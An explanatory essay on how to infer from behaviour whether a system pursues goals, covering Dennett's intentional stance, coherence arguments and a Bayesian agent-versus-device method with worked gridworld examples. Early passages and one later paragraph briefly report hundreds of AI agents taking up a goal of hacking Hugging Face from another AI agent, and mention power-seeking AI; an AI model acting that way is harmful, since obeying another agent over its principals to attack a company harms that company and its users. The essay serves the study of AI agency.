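# Inferring from a system's behaviour whether it pursues goals

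## What it means to say that a system pursues an outcome

Behaviour is goal-directed when one can explain or predict it by its effects. A spider's web makes sense as a way of catching prey, and a chess program's moves as steps towards checkmate. A system is goal-directed to the degree that such explanations work for it. People often explain animals, machines and one another this way, and philosophers have long argued over when such explanations are legitimate. The practical question is when a record of a system's behaviour justifies saying that the system acts for the sake of an outcome.

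The intentions of a program's makers do not settle whether it pursues an outcome. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) accepts the old view that a program has no goals and the goal belongs to its human operator when the program is a calculator or compiler. The view fits AI agents badly. These are programs that browse the web and carry out long projects on their own. In July 2026, hundreds of them took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the goal came from another AI agent rather than a person.

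### A mouse in a grid

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) pointed out that anyone who sees a mouse facing a cat at one hole and cheese at another knows which way it will go, without knowing anything about its training. In a grid version of this example, a mouse starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid, with cheese in the top right corner and a cat in the bottom right. At each step the mouse tries to move up, down, left or right, and stays put if a wall blocks it. An observer sees it go up, up, right, right and reach the cheese.

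Those four moves, together with the cells in which the mouse made them, form a trajectory, which is one recorded sequence of observations and actions. The mouse's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation the mouse can meet. It is written π(a | h), the probability of action a after the history h of everything observed and done so far. The trajectory shows what the mouse did in four cells, but not what it would do in the four other cells without cheese.

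The environment is the rule for what the system observes next, given what has happened so far. If the next state depends only on the current state and action, the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). The grid is an MDP whose state is the mouse's cell.

A candidate goal is stated as a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes. A utility function that assigns value step by step is called a reward function. If the hypothesis is that the mouse is pursuing the cheese, the reward is 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so the value of an action is the expected sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … that follows from it. With γ = 0.9, going up or right from the starting corner has a value of 0.9³ = 0.729, because the mouse then reaches the cheese in four moves. Bumping into a wall first makes it five moves, which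 lowers the value to 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656. Up and right are therefore the two best actions there.

Real systems make mistakes. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) allows for this by supposing that an agent takes one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε, choosing equally often among them, and one of the other actions with probability ε. The likelihood of any such hypothesis about the policy is the probability it gives to the recorded actions, which is π(a₁ | h₁) × π(a₂ | h₂) × … over all the steps. If ε = 0.1, and a fixed rule that doesn't mention cheese has the same error rate, the four moves have the following probabilities under each hypothesis.

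| Hypothesis | Up | Up | Right | Right | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0039 |
| Heads for the cat | 0.033 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.0003 |
| Heads for the cheese | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.164 |
| Goes up until blocked, then right | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.656 |

The record is about 42 times likelier if the mouse is after the cheese than if it wanders at random, and 486 times likelier than if it is heading for the cat. That looks like good evidence for the cheese, until one reads the last row. The fixed rule beats the cheese hypothesis by a factor of four, because it settles the route where the goal leaves two equally short ways open. (An observer who invents a rule after seeing the route should of course pay something for that freedom. The same goes for goals, since with a free enough choice of utility function every policy is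 optimal for something.)

### Acting on forecasts, and only seeming to

One way a system can pursue an outcome is to choose actions by their predicted consequences. Such a system is called a consequentialist, a term that here describes how it produces behaviour, not its ethics. *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives three requirements. The system must forecast what follows from each option, rank the forecast outcomes, and output the option whose forecast ranks highest. A chess program that searches far ahead in the game tree does this, though only for chess.

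Many systems get a similar effect without forecasting anything. A program that has learned the video game Pong by trial and error may repeat whatever won last time, with no model of how moving the paddle affects the game. A rat that has learned a maze may be repeating a series of turns that earlier food rewards reinforced. Natural selection produces webs that catch prey, though it has no mind and no model of the world. In all of these cases, past consequences shape the result, as forecasts do in the chess program. This works as long as the future resembles the past. Arbital notes, for example, that natural selection did not immediately adjust when humans began to use birth control. Human DNA still reflects what led to reproduction in the ancestral environment.

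"The system pursues Y" can mean at least three things. It may mean that the system's behaviour reliably produces Y. It may mean that a goal is the best description of the behaviour, because "it is after Y" predicts what the system does better, or more briefly, than the available accounts that leave Y out. Or it may mean that the system contains something that represents Y and plans for it. Suppose a rat reliably reaches the food in a maze. For some purposes, "it is after the food" may be the most convenient description of what the rat does, but an observer can't tell from this or from the rat's reliability whether it has a mental map or a memorised series of turns. A system can also plan for an outcome without achieving it, as when a weak chess program searches for checkmate on every move but never delivers it.

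### Dennett's stances

Most of the formal work on the claim about description goes back to Dennett, who asked what an observer gains by treating a thing as an agent. He distinguished three strategies for predicting what a system will do. An observer who takes the physical stance uses the system's physical constitution and the laws of physics. An observer who takes the design stance assumes that the system will do what it is designed to do, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains a spring or a battery. An observer who takes the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) explains how to do this. The observer works out what the agent ought to believe and want, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then predicts that it will further its goals in the light of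 its beliefs.

Predictions from the intentional stance usually narrow down what a system will do without identifying the exact action. A typical chess position has very many legal moves, but perhaps half a dozen are worth considering. One can be surer that a much stronger player will win than of any single move they will make. The two entries of 0.45 in the grid show the same feature on a small scale.

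Orseau and colleagues drop the design stance and turn the other two stances into ways of describing a system, either as a device or as an agent. A device description maps inputs directly to outputs without reference to a goal, while an agent description gives the function that the system optimises. They compare the two descriptions using three examples adapted from Dennett.

A falling stone reliably reaches the ground, but describing that outcome as the stone's goal adds nothing to an explanation of its behaviour. Newtonian physics directly predicts that the stone will follow a parabola, while anyone who says the stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it takes that path and not another.

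A thermostat is a borderline case because it can be described about equally simply as a device ("if the temperature is below the setting, start heating") or as an agent ("keep the temperature close to the setting").

By contrast, the go-playing policy network is easier to describe as an agent than as a mechanism. The network is a component of AlphaGo, DeepMind's go program, and it plays at a high level even without the tree search that the full program uses to look ahead. A mechanical description would have to list a great many apparently arbitrary weights, whereas the agent description is just that the network wants to win at go. The network only reacts to the current position, so the case for the intentional stance can be strong even when a system does no explicit look-ahead.

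Dennett raises the worry that the intentional stance works too easily. If the lectern in his lecture room believed that it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted above all to remain there, it would stay put, which is what it does. He answers that this attribution added no predictive power, because everyone already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and its beliefs and desires were chosen to match. With people, animals and chess computers, the stance yields predictions that nobody could otherwise obtain in practice.

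A further worry is that agency only reflects the observer's ignorance. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict a stockbroker's every finger movement and vocal vibration from physics alone. He argues that they would still miss something if they failed to see that indefinitely many other movements would also have counted as ordering 500 shares of General Motors and would have had the same effect on the market. On his view, an observer is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but whether the stance succeeds is an objective fact. For Orseau and colleagues, whether a system counts as an agent also depends on the observer's prior knowledge and on how efficiently the observer can apply each kind of explanation, so their method returns a subjective probability. The two positions are still close, because once the observer's assumptions are stated, how well each description predicts the system's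 recorded behaviour is an objective matter.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, is less willing to attribute a goal to the thermostat. A single mechanism, a switch that closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70, accounts for everything it does. Bennett holds that when a single mechanical account matches the single intentional one, the intentional account is false and should be dropped. For him, an intentional account is justified when it unifies behaviour that mechanical accounts do not. An animal, for example, seeks food in many ways, set off by different sensory inputs. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett doubts that physiology will find anything common to all of them that it does not also find in behaviour unconnected with food, so only their shared goal groups them. This test is useful, but the go network is an awkward case. It runs the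 same arithmetic in every position, so in one sense it has a single mechanism, but nobody could tell from the arithmetic that its moves are all aimed at winning.

### A more demanding list

None of this requires anything in particular inside the system. Richard Ngo, a researcher on AI safety, thinks that an account of agency should. He distinguishes the objective for which evolution or a designer selected a system from the goals that the system itself has, and he describes a system with goals of its own by six abilities:

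- self-awareness: it understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world;
- planning: it considers a wide range of possible sequences of behaviour, long ones included;
- consequentialism: it decides between plans by the value of their outcomes;
- scale: its choice responds to effects that are distant in space and time;
- coherence: the whole system works towards the plan it judges best;
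- flexibility: it changes its plans as circumstances change.

Each of these properties is a matter of degree. A calculator probably has none of them, and a satellite navigator that reroutes drivers around congestion has a little consequentialism but not much of the others. The go network would score poorly too, since it doesn't explicitly search over plans and its play depends only on the board.

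The list is so demanding partly because Ngo is concerned with AI systems that seek power as a means to other ends, and a system with narrow plans and small-scale goals would have little use for power. He also has two objections to the intentional stance. The first is that it works only for an observer who already has some idea of which goals are likely. We have such an idea for people and mice, but with a trillion-parameter neural network it is what we hoped to find out. The second is that a system can try for a goal while choosing badly, in which case its choices alone may mislead. The ε in the mouse example allows only for random mistakes, so a mouse that systematically misjudged distances could easily appear to have a different goal. However, much of Ngo's account is hard to check from outside. For example, four moves in a grid give no evidence of self-awareness.

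### Records, interventions and insides

Recorded behaviour is the natural place to begin, and often it is all an observer has. It is direct evidence of whether a system reliably produces an outcome, and it lets the observer compare descriptions of the system over the situations that happen to be in the record. In the mouse's case, a sceptic could reasonably deny that those situations distinguish a taste for cheese from a habit of going up and then right.

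Moving the cheese can distinguish a mouse that pursues it from one that follows a fixed rule. This is an intervention: the observer sets a variable, or the rule that governs it, from outside and watches what responds. If the observer moves the cheese to the middle of the bottom row, a mouse pursuing it now goes right at once, while a mouse following the fixed rule still goes up. Levine intervenes on a thermostat in the same way. If its output is wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater, each fall in temperature makes it increase the cooling, so it chills the room it was supposed to warm. The thermostat kept the room at its set temperature only while the mechanisms around it stayed the same.

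The remaining kind of evidence is internal states, which bear most directly on whether anything inside the system represents the outcome and plans for it. In a chess program, one can read the search in the source code. In a neural network, one has to look for a world model, an internal representation from which the consequences of actions can be predicted. One way to look is with a probe, a small model trained to read information from the network's internal activations. Dennett thought the goal-like pattern in human behaviour was established beyond doubt, but that a matching pattern in the brain was only a good hypothesis. Whether sufficiently versatile behaviour requires such a structure is a separate conjecture. Dennett added a condition that also applies to probes: an internal feature counts as a representation only through its role in regulating behaviour. If a probe can read the cheese's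 location from the mouse's brain, one must still show that the mouse's moves depend on that information.

Some evidence falls between these kinds. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident relied on transcripts in which the agents reasoned in readable text about how to carry out the hack. Such text is behavioural evidence because it is output, but it can also help produce the agent's next action.

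## What must be fixed before behaviour can count as evidence

The mouse seemed to be seeking the cheese partly because the observer considered only two goals, the cheese and the cat. An observer who can pick any utility function can find one that makes the mouse's behaviour optimal, whatever the mouse does. Every system's behaviour is therefore optimal for some goal, so showing this for a particular system is not evidence that it pursues goals.

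### Every policy is optimal for something

Take any deterministic policy, meaning one that picks a single action π(h) after each history h. Now define a utility function that pays for doing just that:

U(h, a) = 1 if a = π(h), and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the system acts forever, with later rewards discounted by γ. The reward at each step is at most 1, so the total is at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). The policy π reaches this maximum because it gets 1 at every step. Any policy that departs from π in a situation it reaches gets 0 there, so its total is lower. A policy is therefore optimal for U if and only if it behaves as π does in every situation it reaches.

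(The proof needs a small repair if actions can end the run. A policy whose first move switches the system off collects 1 and stops, when refusing that move might let the system collect 1 at many later steps. The repair is to pay 1 only while every earlier action has matched π as well, so that a single departure ends the payments.)

A constant utility function gives every history the same value, so every policy is optimal, including those that act at random.

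For example, suppose a robot is always in one of two rooms, A and B, and at each step either stays or crosses to the other. If its action depends only on the room it is in, it has four possible deterministic policies. The last column of the table gives the rewards for being in a room, if any, that make each policy the only optimal one.

| Policy | In A | In B | Room rewards that single it out |
|---|---|---|---|
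| Settles in B | cross | stay | B worth more than A |
| Settles in A | stay | cross | A worth more than B |
| Never moves | stay | stay | none |
| Shuttles | cross | cross | none |

With γ = 0.9, the shuttling robot collects the full 10 points under the utility function built to fit it, and would collect 9 if it failed to cross on only the first step. It does much worse if the reward is 1 for each step that ends in B and 0 for each that ends in A. Starting in A, a robot that moves to B and stays there then collects 10, while the shuttling robot collects about 5.3 because it keeps leaving B. If A has the higher reward, the mistake is crossing from A to B. When rewards depend only on the room, shuttling is optimal only if both rooms have the same reward, in which case every other behaviour is optimal too.

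The trivial utility function is built from the robot's whole policy, so knowing the whole policy did not rule that function out. A rule that goals could be defined in terms of rooms but not moves did help.

### Coherence theorems and goals

The triviality result undercuts a well-known argument that advanced AI systems will pursue goals. The argument draws on theorems about rational choice. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, concerns preferences between lotteries. If an agent's preferences meet a few conditions, such as transitivity (preferring X to Y and Y to Z means preferring X to Z), there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries as the agent does. Coherence arguments add that an agent whose preferences break such conditions follows a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and does better in at least one situation.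 A system much more intelligent than people would presumably notice and repair any such failing that people could notice. It would therefore look to people like a maximiser of expected utility, a claim the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky put as "sufficiently optimised agents appear coherent". Many readers concluded that such a system would pursue goals, with the dangers that brings.

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, accepts that such a system would look like an expected utility maximiser but denies that anything about goals follows from this. His counterexamples are a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always takes the action whose name starts with "A", and an agent that follows a randomly filled-in table of actions. Each maximises the expected value of a utility function of the kind constructed above, and there is no particular way to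 exploit any of them, yet intuitively none pursues a goal. Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, restates the argument with two premises, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. Together they imply that a system can maximise some utility function without being goal-directed. He calls this argument technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

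Shah argues that a twitching robot could in principle be intelligent, because it might contain a very accurate model of the world that has no effect on what it does. He agrees that nobody would build such a robot, but that is a fact about builders and doesn't follow from any theorem about preferences. Facts about a system's history can provide evidence that the theorems don't. For example, training that grades outcomes will tend to weed out policies that run in circles. Shah also expects that a system containing an explicit utility function would usually pursue goals, because a function that somebody can write down must be fairly simple.

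*There are no coherence theorems* (2023) challenges the argument Shah was answering, but at an earlier step. It points out that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't mention dominated strategies or exploitation, so concluding that an incoherent agent will lose out requires a separate argument for each of the theorem's conditions. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, Ngo (2019) finds Shah broadly correct but thinks the issue is more complex than Shah made it. Ngo later lost confidence in the two definitions he had used.

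Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, makes the most substantial reply. She grants that any behaviour could be coherent, but says that the probabilities of different behaviours matter, and that coherence can change these without ruling any behaviour out. She also argues that coherence depends on how behaviour fits the preferences that produce it. Her example is a bot that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, accepts an upgrade to $7 that adds morning classes, and then saves $1 by agreeing to evening visits only. The owner now pays $6 for something no better than the original $5 deal. If the bot wanted exactly that sequence of purchases, nothing is wrong. But if it prefers memberships, better memberships and money, and weighs them inconsistently from one comparison to the next, it is giving away money that it prefers to keep, and both the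 bot and its makers have a reason to fix that.

Grace guesses that such repairs usually make a system less wasteful and more goal-directed, and rarely turn it into a twitcher. She doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is, and notes that people are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years of it. If she is right, an assessor has some reason to expect goals in an advanced system before observing it. But this doesn't make the system's behaviour better evidence of goals, because the conflict that drives the repairs is inside the system and may not show in what it does. In Grace's illustration, two couples sit in two parked cars. One couple is happy there, and the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars behave identically until somebody gives in.

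Another reply is that coherence does rule out some behaviour if utility depends only on certain outcomes. *A simple toy coherence theorem* places value only on the final state, and *Coherence of caches and agents* similarly considers utility over things "far away", such as the far future. Not every policy is optimal for such a utility function. If only the robot's final room counts, a robot that would switch rooms on the last step, whichever room it was in, is acting optimally only if the two rooms are equally good. However, the toy proof fails when the agent is uncertain which state it is in. The result also depends on what the final state includes. If the robot keeps a log of its moves, one can rank the final logs by how few departures from its policy they contain, and every policy is optimal again.

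### Putting content back

So the claim that a system pursues a goal needs some limit on the variables that goals may mention, but every limit has drawbacks. A security robot that guards two rooms ought to shuttle between them, and it would be odd to say that it has no goal. If the state also includes the time since the robot last checked each room, and the reward falls as those times grow, shuttling is the only optimal policy. Whether the robot counts as goal-directed therefore depends on whether "time since the last check" is a permitted variable. Shah himself remarks that utility functions over snapshots of the world can't capture everything people care about, and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, a theoretical work on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), starts from preferences over whole histories. A rule that goals may not mention histories would exclude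 the goal made up for the twitching robot, but it would also exclude goals such as keeping a promise.

An assessor can instead allow many variables and restrict the class of goals, for instance by giving simple utility functions a higher prior probability, so that one that lists the right action for every history gets a much lower prior. The assessor also needs a rival description to compare the goal with. The cheese hypothesis looked good compared with random movement but poor compared with the fixed rule. Before any of this, the assessor must decide where the system ends and its environment begins.

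Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that choices of this kind are unavoidable. By agency they mean a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. They take their account from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) and divide it into four conditions: the system has a boundary, it is the source of its own actions, it has a goal, and it adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a commitment the observer makes, and they call the four commitments a reference frame.

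The physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick illustrates the boundary between an agent and its surroundings. The stick may belong to either, depending on what the person is doing. A learning program that processes its observations with a neural network raises the same problem. One can put the whole network and its random number generator inside the agent, or only the last few layers, and the optimal policy can differ between the two. Abel and colleagues say that their case doesn't rest on the boundary alone, anticipating the reply that a different boundary just picks out a different system.

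A system can be the source of its own action, as a bird is when it flaps its wings, or it can merely be acted on, like a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over. To draw this distinction in a causal model, one must first choose the model's variables. Kenton and colleagues, who devised a method for finding agents in such models, say that its results depend on that choice.

If any goal counts, the condition of having a goal is trivial, because every system's behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° fits the goal "set the temperature to 20°", and a rock fits the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Abel and colleagues point out that researchers in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, have known since the field began that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour. Distinguishing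 meaningful goals from meaningless ones requires an extra principle, such as a preference for simplicity or Dennett's test of usefulness.

Whether a system adapts also depends on which changes the observer decides to count. A fixed policy always gives the same output for the same input, so it adapts only if the observer counts giving different outputs for different inputs as adapting.

These arguments vary in strength. Abel and colleagues claim only that two plausible sets of variables give opposite verdicts on the source of action in some cases, and on adaptivity for many systems. But their conclusion covers any measurement of any system's agency, and they say that they have neither a rigorous definition of a frame nor a formal proof. Still, for goals at least, the proof above provides most of the support, because every system passes the test unless utility functions are restricted in some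 way.

### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One measure they criticise is maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which scores how much better than chance one can predict a policy by assuming it optimises a given utility function. MacDermott and colleagues, who proposed MEG, illustrate it with a mouse in a grid, and Rajcic and Søgaard challenge the measure by changing the grid.

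In one version of the mouse's grid there is no cheese, so wandering at random is as good a way of pursuing cheese as any other. In another, a stone replaces the mouse and cannot move. In a third, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. MEG handles the empty grid by giving a score of zero to any utility function that the system cannot affect, including constant ones. Rajcic and Søgaard object that zero is then also the highest score available, so it doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal. They add that whether the same rule covers the black hole depends on how one formalises the situation.

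They are right that the score is zero, but this is a limited problem. In these cases, the utility function is effectively constant. When nothing a system does affects an outcome, its behaviour can't reveal whether it is pursuing that outcome, so a score of zero should mean "no evidence from this situation". The problem can be fixed in the mouse example by putting some cheese in the grid.

Their worry about granularity is harder to dismiss. A mouse may want this piece of cheese or any cheese, it may want to eat it now or have it for later, or it may be just as satisfied by anything that relieves its hunger. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. In general, for any goal that consists in making a list of propositions true, there is another goal with one more proposition on the list, and the two are hard to tell apart. Experiments can settle some of these questions,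 for example by replacing the cheese and observing what the mouse does, but no finite set of experiments will settle all of them. The evidence therefore seems to support a set of goals rather than a single one. An assessor can state this limit on precision by naming the alternatives that the test could not separate.

Rajcic and Søgaard also put a second mouse in the grid. Both mice can smell the cheese and they move at the same time, so what is best for each depends on what the other does. If one heads away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell. Single-agent models leave this interaction out, and the game-theoretic models that include it need computation that grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. One can still score one mouse by treating the other's policy as part of the environment, which is a choice about where to draw the system's boundary.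 This fails to the extent that the second mouse would change its policy if it worked out the first one's. A quantity that takes a lot of computation may still be objective, and Rajcic and Søgaard say that absence of measurement is not evidence of absence.

Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that goals can be found by examining a system's internals. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Both linear and non-linear classifiers did no better than chance. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, and that one goal can be realised in so many ways that most pairs of goals become indistinguishable. The experiment is too weak to support these conclusions, because sorting points into two groups is barely goal pursuit. Also, if two networks sort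 the same points differently, their weights must differ, since the weights determine what the networks do. As Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge, the failure could be due to the classifiers.

Their remaining argument is philosophical. If attributing a goal is justified by its usefulness for prediction, several attributions can be equally justified, and a score measures the fit between a system and a modelling framework, not a property of the system alone. This is close to what Abel and colleagues say, and it seems correct, but it raises the question of whether the verdict is arbitrary.

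The verdicts on the two-room robot are relative to the set of goals allowed, just as velocity is relative to a frame. A passenger walking forward through a train may be moving at 5 km/h relative to the carriage and 105 km/h relative to the track, and both figures are objective. Similarly, no goal singles out shuttling if goals may mention only rooms, but one does if they may also mention the time since the last check. Two assessors who report these findings don't disagree, and either could check the other's work. Dennett's claim that the success of the intentional stance is an objective fact still holds if that success is understood as relative to the goals allowed.

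Physicists can convert a velocity from one frame to another, so it hardly matters which frame a report uses, but nobody has a rule for converting goals. A goal that fits the behaviour well under one set of variables may not fit it under another, so an assessor has to defend the choice of frame as well as state it. Abel and colleagues call the choice arbitrary, which is true if it means that the system does not determine it. But they also suggest that one might select frames by their predictive or explanatory power, and by that standard some frames are plainly better than others. It helps to repeat the analysis under a second reasonable frame, because a verdict that holds under both depends less on the assessor's assumptions.

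Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer to study goal-directed behaviour in simulations of many interacting agents. They do accept that existing measures can be useful tools, provided that researchers bring the assumptions into the open and keep to suitable settings. The assumptions should also come before the data. An assessor who picks the frame afterwards can get either verdict on the shuttling robot, and the reader will not know how many frames came first. For a test of the mouse, the assessor would write down:

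- the boundary: what belongs to the mouse, what it can observe, and which actions are open to it;
- the situations: which grids and starting cells the test covers, including some in which different moves bring different amounts of cheese;
- the variables: whether a goal may refer to the mouse's position, to the route it took or to its own moves, and whether all cheese counts as the same;
- the candidate goals: a list, or a rule for generating one, with the prior probability of each;
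- the rival descriptions: random movement and at least one fixed rule, with the same allowance for error as the goals get;
- the failing result: for instance, that the mouse still goes up first after somebody has moved the cheese to the bottom row.

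## Comparing a goal-based description with a stimulus-response description

If an assessor compares "it wants the cheese" with a single stimulus-response rule, the result depends on which rule the assessor chose. Orseau and colleagues instead compare a class of devices with a class of agents that have different candidate goals. Their method uses the system's trajectory and the observer's prior assumptions to calculate the probability that the system is an agent.

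### The calculation

The observer first needs to know how likely the recorded actions are under each class. A class contains many descriptions, so its likelihood is an average of theirs, weighted by their prior probabilities. Such an average is called a mixture. For the devices d and the agents with goals u, the mixtures are

M_d = Σ w_d × P(actions | observations, d)

M_g = Σ w_u × P(actions | observations, u).

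Averaging penalises a flexible class of descriptions. A class that contains a good description of every possible record also contains many bad descriptions of the observed one, and these carry most of the weight.

Each class has a prior probability of ½. The halves cancel in Bayes' rule, leaving

P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

The experiments take place in a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device there sees only its context, which consists of the type of cell in front of it (wall, empty or one of the balloons) and its own last action. Six types of cell and four actions make 24 contexts, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, ways to assign one action to each context. The method also allows for noise. In each context a device may have any set of probabilities for the A possible actions, and all such sets are equally likely beforehand. If the record contains T_c visits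 to context c, and action i followed T_c,i of them, averaging over all these possibilities gives

M_d = the product over contexts of (A − 1)! × (T_c,1! × … × T_c,A!) / (T_c + A − 1)!

This amounts to predicting each action with probability (n + 1)/(N + A), where n is the number of times the action has followed the current context, N is the number of previous visits to that context, and A is the number of possible actions. With four actions, each starts at ¼, and the one taken on the first visit then rises to ⅖.

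For the agents, the observer works out the best actions in every cell for each candidate goal, with a reward of 1 for reaching the balloon and 0 otherwise. The observer then counts how many of the T recorded moves were among the best. Call this number T⁺. The mouse example fixed the error rate ε at 0.1, but here the method averages over all values of ε from 0 to 1, with equal weight on each. If k is the number of best actions at a given step, the result is

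P(actions | u) = 1/(T + 1) × 1/C(T, T⁺) × (1/k for each best move) × (1/(A − k) for each other move),

where C(T, T⁺) is the number of ways to choose T⁺ steps out of T. The factors 1/k and 1/(A − k) share the probability equally among actions that are equally good or equally mistaken.

### Ten moves by hand

Suppose a system with four possible actions makes ten moves, all in the same context. Nine of the moves are the same action, which is the only best one for one of four candidate goals. The tenth is a mistake. The likelihood for that goal is 1/11 × 1/10 × 1/3 = 1/330, and its prior of ¼ brings this down to 1/1320. The device likelihood is 3! × 9! × 1! / 13! = 1/2860. If the other three goals contribute nothing,

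P(agent) = (1/1320) / (1/1320 + 1/2860) ≈ 0.68.

(They contribute almost nothing. A goal for which all ten moves were mistakes has a likelihood of about one in 650,000.)

The order of the moves makes no difference, but the 0.68 is easiest to explain if the mistake comes last. After nine identical moves, the agent side is 1/40 and the device side is 1/220, so P(agent) is about 0.85. The agent description started with an advantage because it gave the best action a probability of ½ on the first move, while the device description gave it only ¼. The mistake then lowers P(agent) to 0.68 because it is less likely under the agent description. By the tenth move, that description gives a mistake of any kind a probability of 1/11, split equally among three actions, so each gets 1/33. The device description gives each of them 1/13.

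The mouse that went up, up, right, right gets a higher score. If its only candidate goals are the cheese and the cat, with equal priors, their likelihoods are 1/20 and 1/720, and M_g is about 0.026. Its four moves fall in four different contexts, if the start counts as one, so the device class gives them a probability of at most (¼)⁴ ≈ 0.004. That makes P(agent) about 0.87. The rule "go up until blocked, then right", which outscored the cheese goal earlier, is still in the device class, but it now shares the weight with every other way of responding to those contexts.

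### People who change their minds

The agent half of the method has a precursor in psychology. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) asked how people work out what somebody is trying to do. Suppose a woman walking down a street suddenly stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be taking an erratic route to her destination, she may have changed her mind about where to go, or she may have finished an errand, such as posting a letter, and set off for her next goal.

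The researchers built a model for each explanation. The first has one fixed goal, the second lets the goal change after any action with a set probability, and the third allows a subgoal on the way. All three use Bayes' rule to infer goals from actions. A fourth, much simpler model assumes that people look only at the latest move and infer that the goal is whatever that move was heading towards. This model is equivalent to the second model with goals that may change after every action.

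In Baker and colleagues' models, worse mistakes are less likely. The probability of an action is proportional to e^(β × value), where β sets how reliably the agent chooses well. If β is 2, an action whose value is one unit below the best is about 0.14 times as likely as the best action, and one whose value is two units below is about 0.02 times as likely. The ε rule makes all mistakes at a given step equally likely, so it gives a short detour the same probability as turning round and heading away from the goal.

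In their first experiment, 16 people watched dots move through simple mazes and rated how likely it was that each dot was heading for each of three marked places. The model with changing goals matched these ratings best. People also took account of routes that a dot had not taken. When a dot went round a wall instead of through a gap in it, they thought it less likely that the dot was heading for a place directly beyond the gap, since the gap would have been a short cut to that place.

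The instructions told participants that the dots were members of an intelligent alien species, each moving towards a goal, so participants did not have to decide whether the dots had goals. Baker and colleagues suggested extending their framework to infer whether something is an intentional agent, and the device class makes that inference possible.

Orseau and colleagues adopted the idea that goals can change. They set the probability of switching at step t to 1/(t + 1), so a change of goal becomes less likely as the record gets longer. This restriction matters because an agent that could change its goal freely at every step would fit almost any path. The formula that averages over ε does not combine well with switching, so when goals could change they used an average over 50 values of ε instead.

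### What happened in the gridworld

The results are negative log likelihoods, so a lower number means a better fit. Each point of difference between the two descriptions' scores changes the odds by a factor of e, about 2.7. A description that gives all four actions equal probability would score ln 4 ≈ 1.39 per move. The last column is calculated from the difference between the device and agent scores.

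| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | about 940 to 1 for agent |
| Reaches a balloon by a slow route | 83.53 | 72.04 | about 98,000 to 1 for agent |
| Switches goal, with switching allowed | 64.49 | 30.30 | about 7 × 10¹⁴ to 1 for agent |
| Switches goal, with switching not allowed | 64.49 | 92.14 | about 10¹² to 1 for device |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | about 12 to 1 for device |

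The rows for goal switching use the same record. The system heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. If the agent must have a single goal throughout, half of this journey looks like mistakes, and the device description scores much better. Allowing a switch reverses this result. With four goals, a switch at step 20 adds about ln 21 + ln 4 ≈ 4.4 to the score, whereas the agent description improves by about 62. The result can therefore depend entirely on whether the observer thought to let goals change.

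The method also tracks which goal the system seems to have. In this run, it cannot determine at first which balloon the system is heading for after the turn. It assigns high confidence to the green one only once the system has entered the corridor in the middle of the grid.

The slow route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, yet it produced much stronger odds than the direct one. Orseau and colleagues explain that this balloon is hard to reach, which makes up for the poor route. The longer record also strengthens the odds, because small advantages add up over many moves. So the posterior probability measures how confident the observer should be that the agent description is better, not how well the system pursues the goal. A clumsy system with a long record can receive a higher probability than an efficient one with a short record.

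In the random run, neither description predicts the moves well. Assigning equal probability to every possible move would score 138.63 over the hundred moves, which is better than either description's score. This is not apparent from the posterior probability of 0.92 for "device", because the method has to divide all the probability between two classes. An assessor should therefore also report the two likelihoods and compare each with chance.

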